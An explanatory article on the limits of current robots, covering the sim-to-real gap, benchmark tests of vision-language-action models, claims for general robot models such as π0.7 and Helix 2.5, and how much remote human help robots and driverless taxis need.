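Many companies train robots in simulation because a computer can run through many repetitions in seconds without wearing out a robot. The simulator calculates what each motion would do, and training favours the motions that work best in those calculations. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* lists friction, squishy materials and quirks of lighting among the details that make a task that is easy in simulation fail in reality. For example, a simulated towel might slide over the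 table with the same friction everywhere, but a real towel catches on its hem, so a flick of the arm that flattened every simulated towel leaves the real one bunched up.

The size of the gap depends on the task. Engineers can model a robot's own body and a flat floor fairly well, which makes dancing comparatively simple. As Brian Machado of the company Bracket Bot told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything". But a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently when a robot picks them up. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that robots that can do backflips may still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

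A company that trains a robot mainly on skills that simulate well gets what Jim Fan calls a "blind gymnast", a robot that falls over at an unexpected kerb. But such robots can be made to sense obstacles. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that uses its own sensors to vault obstacles at about 3 metres per second. It also climbed a wall 1.25 metres high, almost its own height, and kept going for 60 seconds on a complex course. Seeing obstacles removes one cause of such falls, but vaulting a box doesn't involve handling objects that bend or slip in the hand.

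Developers can narrow the gap by scattering random trip hazards through the simulation, but this prepares the robot only for the kinds of hazard they included. They can also replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a system that has learnt from recordings to generate an interactive video of a real scene. World models also struggle to simulate situations outside their own training data, according to Hindustan Times.

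Another remedy is to correct the simulator with measurements from a real robot and then continue training in it. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* reports that this approach, which the researchers call "real2sim2real", substantially reduced a humanoid's errors in following jumps, kicks and squats. These are again movements of the robot's own body, which the simulator already modelled best.

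### What the Stanford figures measure

Stanford HAI reports much higher success rates for robots on short tasks than on household activities. On RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as picking up objects, stacking them and operating simple mechanisms, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time as of January 2026, up from about 48% in 2022. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of household activities chosen from surveys of what people want robots to do, the winning team in a 2025 competition fully completed 12.4% of tasks. With credit for partly finished tasks, the team scored about 26%.

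eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* presents the contrast as a gap between controlled robotics and "real-world home performance". The Index invites this reading, because its chapter highlights refer to "real household tasks". However, the body of the same chapter calls BEHAVIOR-1K a simulation benchmark and describes its homes as simulated. Both figures therefore come from software, and no physical robot failed at 88% of anyone's chores.

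The results on RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K are better evidence about long tasks than about real homes. RLBench tasks are short, while BEHAVIOR-1K tasks are long and require the robot to move around as well as handle objects. Length alone could explain the difference in results. A robot that completed each stage of a 19-stage chore 89.4% of the time would finish the whole chore only about 12% of the time.

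Physical robots could score lower than 12.4%, because real kitchens contain friction and soft packaging that simulators handle poorly. They could also score higher if a company chooses chores that suit its machine, as Figure did for its tests in unfamiliar homes.

### Moving the camera, the objects and the words

Brittleness is easier to measure when researchers keep the task the same and change one thing at a time. Several groups have done this with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. They test vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. Many of these models succeed in more than 90% of standard LIBERO tests.

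Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that robot models' scores on the LIBERO benchmark mean little because the tests nearly copy the training tasks. The instruction, objects, scene and goal are the same, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. When the researchers moved the objects further, the success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

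When the robots failed, they seemed to be repeating memorised movements. After the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for the spot where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, it picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements. A model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

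*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models against seven kinds of change. Its benchmark has 10,030 variants of the standard tasks, and its official rules allow developers to train only on the standard demonstrations (*DIVA*, 2026). The table gives success rates for two of the ten models and for MCF-Proto, a method that *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* introduced in May 2026. On the unaltered tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% and π0 scored 94.2%.

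| What the researchers changed | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | π0 (2025) | MCF-Proto (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 56.4% | 13.8% | 69.7% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 31.9% | 6.0% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 58.8% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Background textures | 93.3% | 81.4% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| Added or displaced objects | 74.2% | 68.9% | 82.1% |

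Changes in geometry reduced performance much more than changes in appearance. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers an explanation. Many models express every motion in coordinates fixed to the room, so the same action, such as closing on the handle, requires quite different numbers when the arm starts elsewhere. Moving the camera also breaks the link the model has learnt between a spot in the image and a spot on the table. MCF-Proto describes motions relative to what the robot currently observes, which removes part of the problem.

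A camera on the robot's wrist helps too, because it moves with the hand. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 10.4% of attempts when the main camera was moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera but left the wrist camera on, the models they tested still succeeded in roughly 43% to 67% of attempts.

The models coped with rephrased instructions largely because the instructions hardly affected what they did, so the results for wording are less reassuring than they look. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with a blank instruction as with the proper one. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always called for the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually still fetched the soup.

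Progress since then has been quick but uneven. *ΔWAM* (2026), published in October, reports 96.2% success when the arm starts in a different pose, which had been the worst weakness a year earlier. Its model succeeds 60.9% of the time when the camera moves and 58.4% when the layout changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5, compared with 69.6% for the best of the ten original models. That paper's new model handles image noise better than any other it was compared with, but its score drops to 9.8% when the camera moves.

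### Do the tests exaggerate?

Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, and some are, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. But others double the camera's distance or swing it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. Anyone would notice changes that large, so a robot that fails after them is not quite brittle. A factory can also prevent such changes by bolting its camera down.

Results for moved objects also depend on the severity of the test. π0 scores 68.9% for layout in *LIBERO-Plus* and zero for position in *LIBERO-PRO*. The layout score averages tests with displaced targets and tests with added clutter, and clutter barely lowers π0's score. The position score covers displaced targets alone, and Zhou and colleagues found that π0 failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, presumably 20 centimetres, which is a small move for a towel on a table.

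The official rules also forbid the obvious remedy, which is to train on more varied examples. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 such examples, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Much of the fragility therefore came from narrow training data, which a developer can fix. But success from a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The extra examples also varied the same things as the test, so they widened the range of conditions the robot could handle without showing that it could cope with a kind of change missing from its training.

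The tests are too easy in another respect, because they mostly change one thing at a time, whereas moving a robot to a second laundry changes the table, the light and the camera together. If two changes each cut success from 100% to 80% and acted independently, success with both would be 64%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT in 2,000 trials and consistently found lower success than independence would predict.

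These percentages can't be applied to a particular robot in a particular building. The ranking of difficulties is more reliable because it agrees with what people in the industry report. Florence told Understanding AI that coping with a different background is "basically" solved, at least for his company, and he gave the backpack with buckles as his example of what remains hard.

### What demonstrations leave out

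A demonstration has the opposite bias, since a company chooses what to show. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges for robots, such as washing a greasy pan and putting a key in a lock. Physical Intelligence, which calls them the "Robot Olympics", demonstrated ten of them within about three and a half months, a pace that Holson called "wild". Yet Understanding AI reports that the company's robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. At that success rate, a company that films three attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success.

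Published success rates also need careful reading. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports 99% success on fiddly jobs such as cutting zip ties and seating graphics cards, but the measure allows up to eight attempts at each part of the job. Each retry made use of the previous failure, which is a valuable ability in itself. If the attempts had been independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would have reached 99% within eight tries. Retrying is also harmless only when a failed attempt breaks nothing, and a snapped connector on a graphics card would end the job.

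Some demonstrations are informative because the company had little chance to prepare. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Generalist showed two robot arms putting a phone into its box and taking it out again. Visiting roboticists admired it mainly because the company said it had only a few days to get ready and had done no training in the exhibition hall. In earlier years, a change of lighting could ruin a demonstration.

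On 20 August 2026, Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI, another start-up, has made a similar claim for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. Both claims come from the companies themselves. If they are true, adding a new task could require one demonstration instead of the 176 needed for the sock. But a robot that learns a task from one example may still fail when the table is higher or the towel is damp.

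## Whether general-purpose robot models remove the limits

The forecast would be wrong if a single model could do most physical jobs without being trained for each one. Robot makers have made progress towards this. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence got a pair of heavy industrial arms to fold shirts, although it had never recorded those arms folding laundry. In September, Figure's humanoid made beds in homes it had not entered before.

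Using a new pair of arms, working in a new house and doing a new chore are different challenges, and success at one does not imply success at the others. Interpreting the results therefore requires knowing what the robot had already been trained on.

### How a robot foundation model works

Engineers usually build a general-purpose robot model from a vision-language model, a neural network trained to relate images and text. A vision-language model can identify a towel in a photograph and describe how to fold one, but it cannot move anything. Engineers add a part that produces movements, then train the combined model on recordings of robots at work.

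*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's general-purpose robot model. It joins Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to an "action expert" with 860 million. The model receives a prompt, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, some of them from the previous few seconds. It returns 50 movement commands at a time, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer set, so the next commands can allow for a change such as a towel slipping.

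The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into movements in five passes. This helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If one demonstrator lifts a towel by its left corner and another lifts it by its right, a network that learned the average would reach for the middle, but one that starts from random numbers can reach for either corner.

Training makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot saw and what its prompt contained. In symbols, it tries to maximise the average, over all the recordings, of

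log π(a | o, C)

Here *a* is the next stretch of movement in a recording, *o* is what the robot had recently observed, and *C* is the prompt. The policy π gives the probability of *a* given *o* and *C*. The action expert maximises an approximation of this quantity.

In the company's earlier models, *C* was a short description of the task. In π0.7, *C* can also name the next step, include pictures of how the scene should look afterwards, and label the recording by its length, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake. The labels let engineers train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to be clumsy. When the robot performs a task, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

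Ai and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by training eight models on recordings of people steering robots to fold shirts and shorts. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or all of them, each time with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without labels, the extra recordings could make a model worse.

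Some developers then fine-tune the general model for each job. Figure does this with Helix 2.5, but the model's initial training was unusual. It started from random parameters and learned from a collection of human behaviour called Index, whereas its predecessor, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026).

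### One model for many trained jobs

Physical Intelligence had trained separate models to make espresso, build cardboard boxes and fold laundry. It improved each through reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns through practice which actions work. π0.7 matched these specialised models without fine-tuning, and built more boxes and folded more loads of varied laundry per hour than they did.

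This is strong evidence that one general model can hold the skills of several specialised ones without being worse at their jobs. It is weaker evidence that specialised training is unnecessary, because π0.7 learned partly from recordings made while the specialists were being trained. Performance fell when Ai and colleagues left out all recordings of robots working on their own.

π0.7 also follows instructions better than its predecessors. *π0.5* (2025) describes the company's April 2025 model, and its full title claims "open-world generalization". A year later, Ai and colleagues compared that model with π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They gave the robots 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items away and wiping up spills, and π0.7 followed significantly more of them.

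The researchers also tested whether the models would follow instructions that contradicted their training recordings, because older models tended to ignore instructions. The recordings always showed rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub, and the researchers asked for the reverse. Older models did poorly, but π0.7 could usually follow the instructions. To move a plate from the microwave to the fridge, when every recording showed the opposite movement, it needed generated pictures of each step as well as words.

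The pictures come from a second model with 14 billion parameters. It takes 1.25 seconds to produce a set on four Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, and π0.7 itself runs on a fifth. A home robot would need a smaller model or a dependable connection to a data centre.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Most of the company's laundry recordings came from a small two-armed robot. The industrial arms, a pair of UR5es, are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, so replaying the recorded movements on them would have failed. On the small robot, people tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms.

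It folded 80% of the shirts successfully. Ten experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time at the same task on the same arms. None of them had folded a shirt with those arms before, and they had no warm-up.

The match is less exact than it looks. Each operator made three attempts, and a rate of 80% from 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 63% and 90%. The reported 80.6% can't come from exactly 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. The paper's text doesn't give the number of attempts for the robot. The operators were also controlling an awkward machine, and with their own hands they would hardly ever fail to fold a shirt already laid flat on the table.

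Still, this transfer is useful. A company could collect demonstrations on cheap, light arms and use the skill on strong industrial ones, which people find hard to steer precisely. The task was not new to the model, though, because its training data included a lot of laundry.

### The dispute over the air fryer

Physical Intelligence tested its robot on a new task, cooking a sweet potato. According to *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

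The engineers then used the coaching sessions to train a second network to give the instructions. On five tasks that were new to the model, the robot did about as well with this network as with the human coach. Nobody had to steer the arms to record new demonstrations, so a task that once took hours of demonstrations might take a few spoken lessons. This is much less work than the usual training, but the robot still has to be trained for each new task.

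The company also looked for the source of the robot's knowledge and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public dataset made with a different arm. It described all of these as "quite different" from what its own robot did. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in one DROID clip, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The clip therefore shows most of the supposedly new task, with a bottle instead of a sweet potato.

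A robot can succeed at an apparently new task in several ways. It may repeat a recorded task with a different object. It may combine familiar skills in an order that nobody has demonstrated, which roboticists call compositional generalisation. Or it may learn a movement that appears in none of its recordings. The robot cannot have learned a new movement in the air fryer task, because the recordings included opening, filling and closing an air fryer. It may have combined familiar skills, but an observer could not easily tell this from repeating a recorded task with a different object.

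Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. They argue that remixing skills is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that the practical benefit is the same either way. They have a point, because an owner who wants a cooked potato has no reason to care how the robot cooks it. Fifty basic skills can also form more than six million sequences of four, and even if only one in a thousand were useful, nobody could demonstrate them all.

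If the robot was combining separate skills, it should also cope with many other appliances that have drawers, doors and knobs. But if it was close to copying the DROID clip, the owner can infer little from its success about how it would handle a pressure cooker with a locking lid. Engineers could find out which by deleting every air-fryer recording from the training data, retraining the model and repeating the test.

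Ai and colleagues ran a coarser experiment of this kind. When they removed the 20% of the data with the greatest variety of tasks, performance on short new tasks fell much further than when they removed a random 20%. Variety therefore helps more than quantity. But the varied recordings could have contained near copies of the test tasks as well as parts the model could recombine, so the experiment does not settle the dispute.

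The results on short tasks are encouraging. Without coaching or recordings made for these tasks, the robot could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues put the overall success rate at 60–80% for unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% for tasks in the training data. At 70%, someone who gave the robot three unfamiliar jobs a day would find all three done about one day in three.

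### Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes

Figure set stricter rules for its test in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae reports that the company decided how to score the test before it began and allowed no partial credit. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, taking at most a minute on each. It had three minutes to fold each towel, with the four corners within about an inch of each other. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third and leave the cloth smooth. An attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

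The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. This is the 56% in Figure's headline. With so many attempts, the margin of error from chance is only about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more because attempts in the same home share furniture and light.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't show how well the robot handled individual objects. If it tidied living rooms at the overall rate of 56%, it must have put away each of the 14 toys about 96% of the time, since 0.96 to the power of 14 is about 0.56. To clear the whole floor in 99% of attempts, it would need to succeed with each toy 99.93% of the time.

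智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese report on the roughly four hours of video that Figure released, describes the company's robot missing its grip on the last object in a room and trying again from another angle. The robot folded four towels almost without error, but took more than five minutes.

Figure calls the results "zero-shot", a term for success without training on the case at hand. Only the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, stresses that Figure had adapted the model to tidying, folding and bed-making with data from other places. Each chore had its own fixed version of the network. Figure therefore tested three specialised versions of a general model. They transferred to new homes, but Figure did not test whether any of them could do a fourth chore.

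The comparison with the 9% model has a similar limitation. Figure trained two networks on the same task data, with the same design and settings, but one had already learned from Index and the other started from random parameters. (Леви gives 8.3% for the latter.) The result shows convincingly that learning from human behaviour beats having no earlier training, but few developers would start a robot from nothing. A more useful comparison would be with a network that started from a vision-language model, as Helix 02 did. Figure's test cannot show how much Index adds to that.

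智东西 reports that Helix 2.5 needed only half as much task data as Helix 02, which is weak evidence that Index helps. However, several things changed between the two models, so Index may not account for the whole reduction.

### Language models as planners

The coach who talked π0.7 through using the air fryer supplied only knowledge of what to do next, not the movements themselves. A general language model contains plenty of such knowledge and could plausibly do the coaching. The Decoder notes that π0.7 does not reason through a task in advance, but Physical Intelligence suggests that later models could generate several approaches, try one and revise the plan based on the outcome.

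OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which taught itself to paint with a robot arm, seems to have come closer to acquiring a skill than π0.7 did with the air fryer. But painting is a forgiving test, because the canvas stays still while the model computes its next movement and a stray brushstroke doesn't damage anything.

π0.7 takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to compute its next movements, which is too slow for some corrections, such as those needed when a glass starts to slip. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a common solution, which is to stack slower layers on top of faster ones. The top layer interprets the scene and plans the sequence of actions. The middle layer turns images into target positions for the joints 200 times a second, and the bottom layer adjusts balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

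With this arrangement, a better language model improves the robot's plan but not its physical skills. The plan may include undoing a backpack's buckles, but the robot will still fail if it has never learned to squeeze one. In the coaching experiment, Ai and colleagues also gave their older models step-by-step guidance, and those models did very poorly because they could not carry out the instructions.

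Better planners should therefore help most with chores that consist of familiar movements in an unfamiliar order. They could also detect a failed step and have the robot retry it. A robot still needs practice or demonstrations to learn movements it cannot yet make, even if it can describe them well.

### Will more data be enough?

Figure's *Introducing Index* includes the heading "Generalization is a Data Problem". On this view, language models became general because the internet held an enormous amount of text, and robots have lagged because nobody had a comparable record of physical work. Figure is now paying for such a record. Леви reports that more than 86,000 people a week contribute video through a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of footage every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure has also committed $3.5 billion to computing for Helix.

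The π0.7 experiments give this view some support, since varied data improved performance on new tasks, as does the jump from 9% to 56%. Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* claims that Helix learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. Navigation is easier than handling objects, however, and a video of someone's hands does not record how hard they squeezed.

Figure says it has also found a scaling law for transfer from people to robots, meaning a regular relation between the amount of human data and the robot's performance. Even if this law holds, dependable robots could still be a long way off. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in data halved the failure rate, cutting failures from 44% to 1% would take nearly 300,000 times as much data. A steeper law would require far less, so how quickly failures fall as data grows matters as much as whether the law exists.

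*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports in its headline that others in the industry think Figure's model cannot generalise at all. This criticism goes too far if it refers to places and objects, because the robot finished more than half of its chores with bedding and toys it had not encountered before. It is much more persuasive about tasks. The table shows what was new in each case.

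| Test | What was new | What the model had already learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 making espresso, boxes and folded laundry | Little | The same tasks, partly from specialist models | Matched the specialists |
| π0.7 folding shirts with industrial arms | The robot | Folding laundry with other arms | 80% success |
| π0.7 loading an air fryer, uncoached | The kitchen and, arguably, the task | Closing an air fryer; another arm putting a bottle in one | Unfinished |
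| Helix 2.5 doing three chores | The homes and objects | The same chores in other places | 56% success |

Most of these numbers come from the companies that built the robots. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure's results have not been independently peer reviewed. Outsiders have tested π0.5 in simulation, where it handled altered scenes better than earlier models but was still far from reliable. Figure deserves credit for publishing a modest success rate under strict rules. According to Market Business News, the company also cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

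On this evidence, general models have made robots less dependent on the room where they learned a job, and have allowed one model to do many jobs. They have done less to reduce the need for training on each job. Performance drops from over 90% on familiar tasks to 60–80% on unfamiliar ones, which is too low for an owner who wants to leave the house while the robot works.

General models may even increase the number of specialised robots in commercial use at first. If a general model halves the data needed for a new task, or replaces demonstrations with spoken coaching, many jobs that were too small to justify a robot become worth automating. A laundry, a bakery and a pharmacy could each buy the same machine and have it trained for a single task. Each business would then rely on a robot that might be able to do the other two jobs but had not been tested on them.

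## How much human help a limited robot needs

A laundry that buys a towel-folding robot still needs somebody to pick up the towels it drops. The time this person spends on the robot depends on how often it fails and how long each failure takes to fix. A robot whose success rate looks excellent in a demonstration can still need help every hour or two.

### From success rates to failures

Most jobs have several steps that must all go right. If a robot completes each of ten steps 99% of the time, and the steps don't affect one another, it finishes the whole job about 90% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 10 is 0.904. At 95% per step, it finishes only about 60% of the time.

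Repeating a short job all day also produces many failures. Figure has not published the success rate of its robot at BMW. If the rate were 99%, the robot would have misplaced 900 of the 90,000 parts it moved in 1,250 hours, or about one every 83 minutes.

Earlier buyers were much less patient. Moravec reports that industrial customers in the 1990s routinely rejected mobile robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got lost, wedged themselves in a corner, rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs. Customers forgave a mistake if the robot had gone six months without one.

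The BMW robot worked for about six months, so to pass the same test it could have misplaced only about one part in 90,000, a success rate of roughly 99.999%. The comparison is a little unfair, because a misplaced part does less harm than a robot falling down the stairs. A buyer can tolerate far more failures when they are harmless and somebody is there to correct them.

### The staffing rule

Some failures need no person at all, such as when Amazon's Vulcan fails to stow an item but keeps hold of it. For staffing, the failure rate should count only the failures that a person has to deal with. The human time that one robot uses is then:

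human minutes per robot-hour = tasks per hour × failure rate × minutes per failure

Suppose a robot attempts 60 tasks an hour, 1% of them fail, and each failure takes a person two minutes to fix. The robot then fails 0.6 times an hour and needs 1.2 minutes of human time per hour, so one person can cover at most 60 ÷ 1.2 = 50 robots. The last column of the table shows what happens if the helper also has to walk for ten minutes to deal with each failure.

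| Failure rate | Failures per robot-hour | Human minutes per robot-hour | Most robots per person | Most robots per person with walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 50 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 500 | 83 |

A firm with 500 robots needs ten helpers if the robots succeed 99% of the time, but only one if they succeed 99.9% of the time. That difference in success rate would be hard to notice in a film of the robot at work.

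By the same arithmetic, even an unreliable robot can save a lot of labour. If a person needs a minute for each task, 60 tasks take an hour by hand. If a robot fails at 5% of them and each failure takes two minutes to fix, it needs six minutes of human help. It would have to fail at half the tasks before it saved no labour.

### What the rule does not count

The table assumes that the helper is busy every minute. Failures come at random, so a helper covering 50 robots at a 1% failure rate will sometimes have nothing to do and sometimes have several stopped robots waiting. If the time per fix also varies randomly around an average of two minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of nearly ten minutes before help begins. With 25 robots, the average wait falls below two minutes, but the helper is idle about half the time. A firm therefore has to pay for either idle helpers or idle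 robots. Many robots can also need help at once for the same reason. When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent more requests than its staff could answer promptly (Waymo, 2026).

Reaching a robot can take longer than repairing it. A ten-minute walk turns a two-minute fix into a twelve-minute job, and a technician who has to drive to a stranded delivery robot may lose an hour.

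A helper also needs time to understand what has gone wrong. Somebody who covers 50 robots hasn't been watching the one that failed, so they have to work out from camera images what it was trying to do. The "minutes per failure" should include this time, because a company that times only the fix will hire too few people.

Robots also wear out, however well they do their tasks. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. A joint that bent once every three seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that number in a little over two years.

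Finally, somebody has to set the robot up. Moravec found that most buyers of the best mobile robots of the 1990s lost interest once they realised that every route change needed an experienced programmer, who was hard to find.

### Helping from a distance

A business with a single robot is hurt most by the time lost to walking and interruptions. At a 5% failure rate, the robot needs six minutes of help an hour, split across three interruptions. A baker who has to stop kneading every 20 minutes will lose much more than six minutes. Remote help lets many small customers share one team, and nobody has to walk to the robot. It works only when the helper can solve the problem through the robot's cameras and arms, so somebody in the room still has to fetch a towel from behind the table.

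Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two partners that use remote staff to help their robots. Weave Robotics' robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and its remote specialists step in when a garment isn't turning out presentable. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and a remote team takes over when the model has difficulty. One film shows an Ultra robot packing orders through a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

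If that figure is a share of time, as it is in Weave's results, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Under the staffing rule, one person could cover at most 27 such robots. The companies chose which shift to publish, so the robot may need more help on an ordinary one.

1X sells its home robot NEO for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month, and owners schedule remote experts in advance. Scheduling reduces waiting because the company can spread the sessions over the day. But an expert who supervises a whole chore spends far longer than two minutes on it. At an assumed cost of $15 an hour, the monthly fee would pay for 33 hours of supervision, or about an hour a day, with nothing left over for the robot. Market Business News says a buyer has to count the remote operator's involvement when judging a robot's cost and autonomy.

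Cheaper labour makes frequent help affordable. If a helper costs a fifth as much, a firm can hire five times as many for each robot for the same money. Hindustan Times reports that some companies employ people in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous delivery robots, and suggests that remote operation alone may be enough to make some robots profitable.

### Waymo's 70 agents

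A driverless taxi is a specialised robot, since it does one job in a limited set of places. More is known about remote help for driverless vehicles than for any other kind of robot, because the American senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about it in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, was among those that replied.

When a Waymo car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote assistance agents. An agent might confirm that the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software then uses or rejects the answer. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent can then help another car. Waymo added in its letter to Markey that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an agent answers.

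The companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Motional's car stops and sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or replace it, for instance with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. If this fails, Motional may send somebody in person. As a last resort, Tesla also lets its staff drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. This avoids waiting for someone to come and move the car, but makes its safety depend on the connection and on the remote driver's view of the street.

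Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February. It had kept its staffing confidential until that month, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. Each week, its fleet of 3,000 cars was driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides. There were therefore about 43 cars per agent, or somewhat fewer excluding parked cars. Human Progress (2026) contrasts this with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

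These figures limit how much help Waymo's cars could have received. Seventy agents provide 705,600 minutes of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride. The cars must have used less than that, because agents spend some of their time waiting. The limit does not show how often cars requested help, since a ride could include ten ten-second questions or one 90-second conversation and still be within it.

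Keeping 70 people on duty at all hours also requires many more than 70 employees. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, so filling one post around the clock takes four people. On the same schedule, Waymo would need about 280 agents. Its staffing may have changed since February, because the fleet had grown to more than 4,000 cars by September, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026).

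A helper can also make matters worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out because it relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. Yet all seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The staffing rule assumes that every intervention succeeds. If some don't, a company also needs either time to check the helpers' answers or software that reliably rejects the bad ones.

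### What companies disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people help their vehicles. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about its software, because the cars resolve most requests without help. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that companies have no standard way of counting sessions, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo also told California's regulator that nobody can be sure a stopped car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each case.

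These are good reasons not to rank companies by their raw totals, but weaker reasons to publish nothing, because a company could report how many minutes its staff spent helping per thousand miles and explain how it counted them. A buyer of a fleet of warehouse robots would need the equivalent figure to work out how many people to hire.

Secrecy also makes people suspicious, because some companies have presented human work as automation. In *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, Sims describes a supposedly autonomous drive-through ordering system whose orders mostly went through remote workers in the Philippines. Tesla's humanoids also relied on human help at a company event in 2024. Sims's article first described Waymo's cars as "switching control" to remote drivers, which the outlet later corrected. Readers who confuse remote assistance with remote operation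 will think the cars are much less capable than they are.

### Strangers in the house

Remote help for a home robot lets a stranger see inside the home. Vehicle companies can limit what their staff see. Motional, for example, gives its agents no access to the cameras and microphones inside the car. The same limit cannot work for a home robot, because it works in the rooms its owner might want to keep private.

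Market Business News advises buyers to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings. If sessions are scheduled, owners know when somebody will be watching and can put away bank letters beforehand, but they get no such warning if the robot can request help at any moment.

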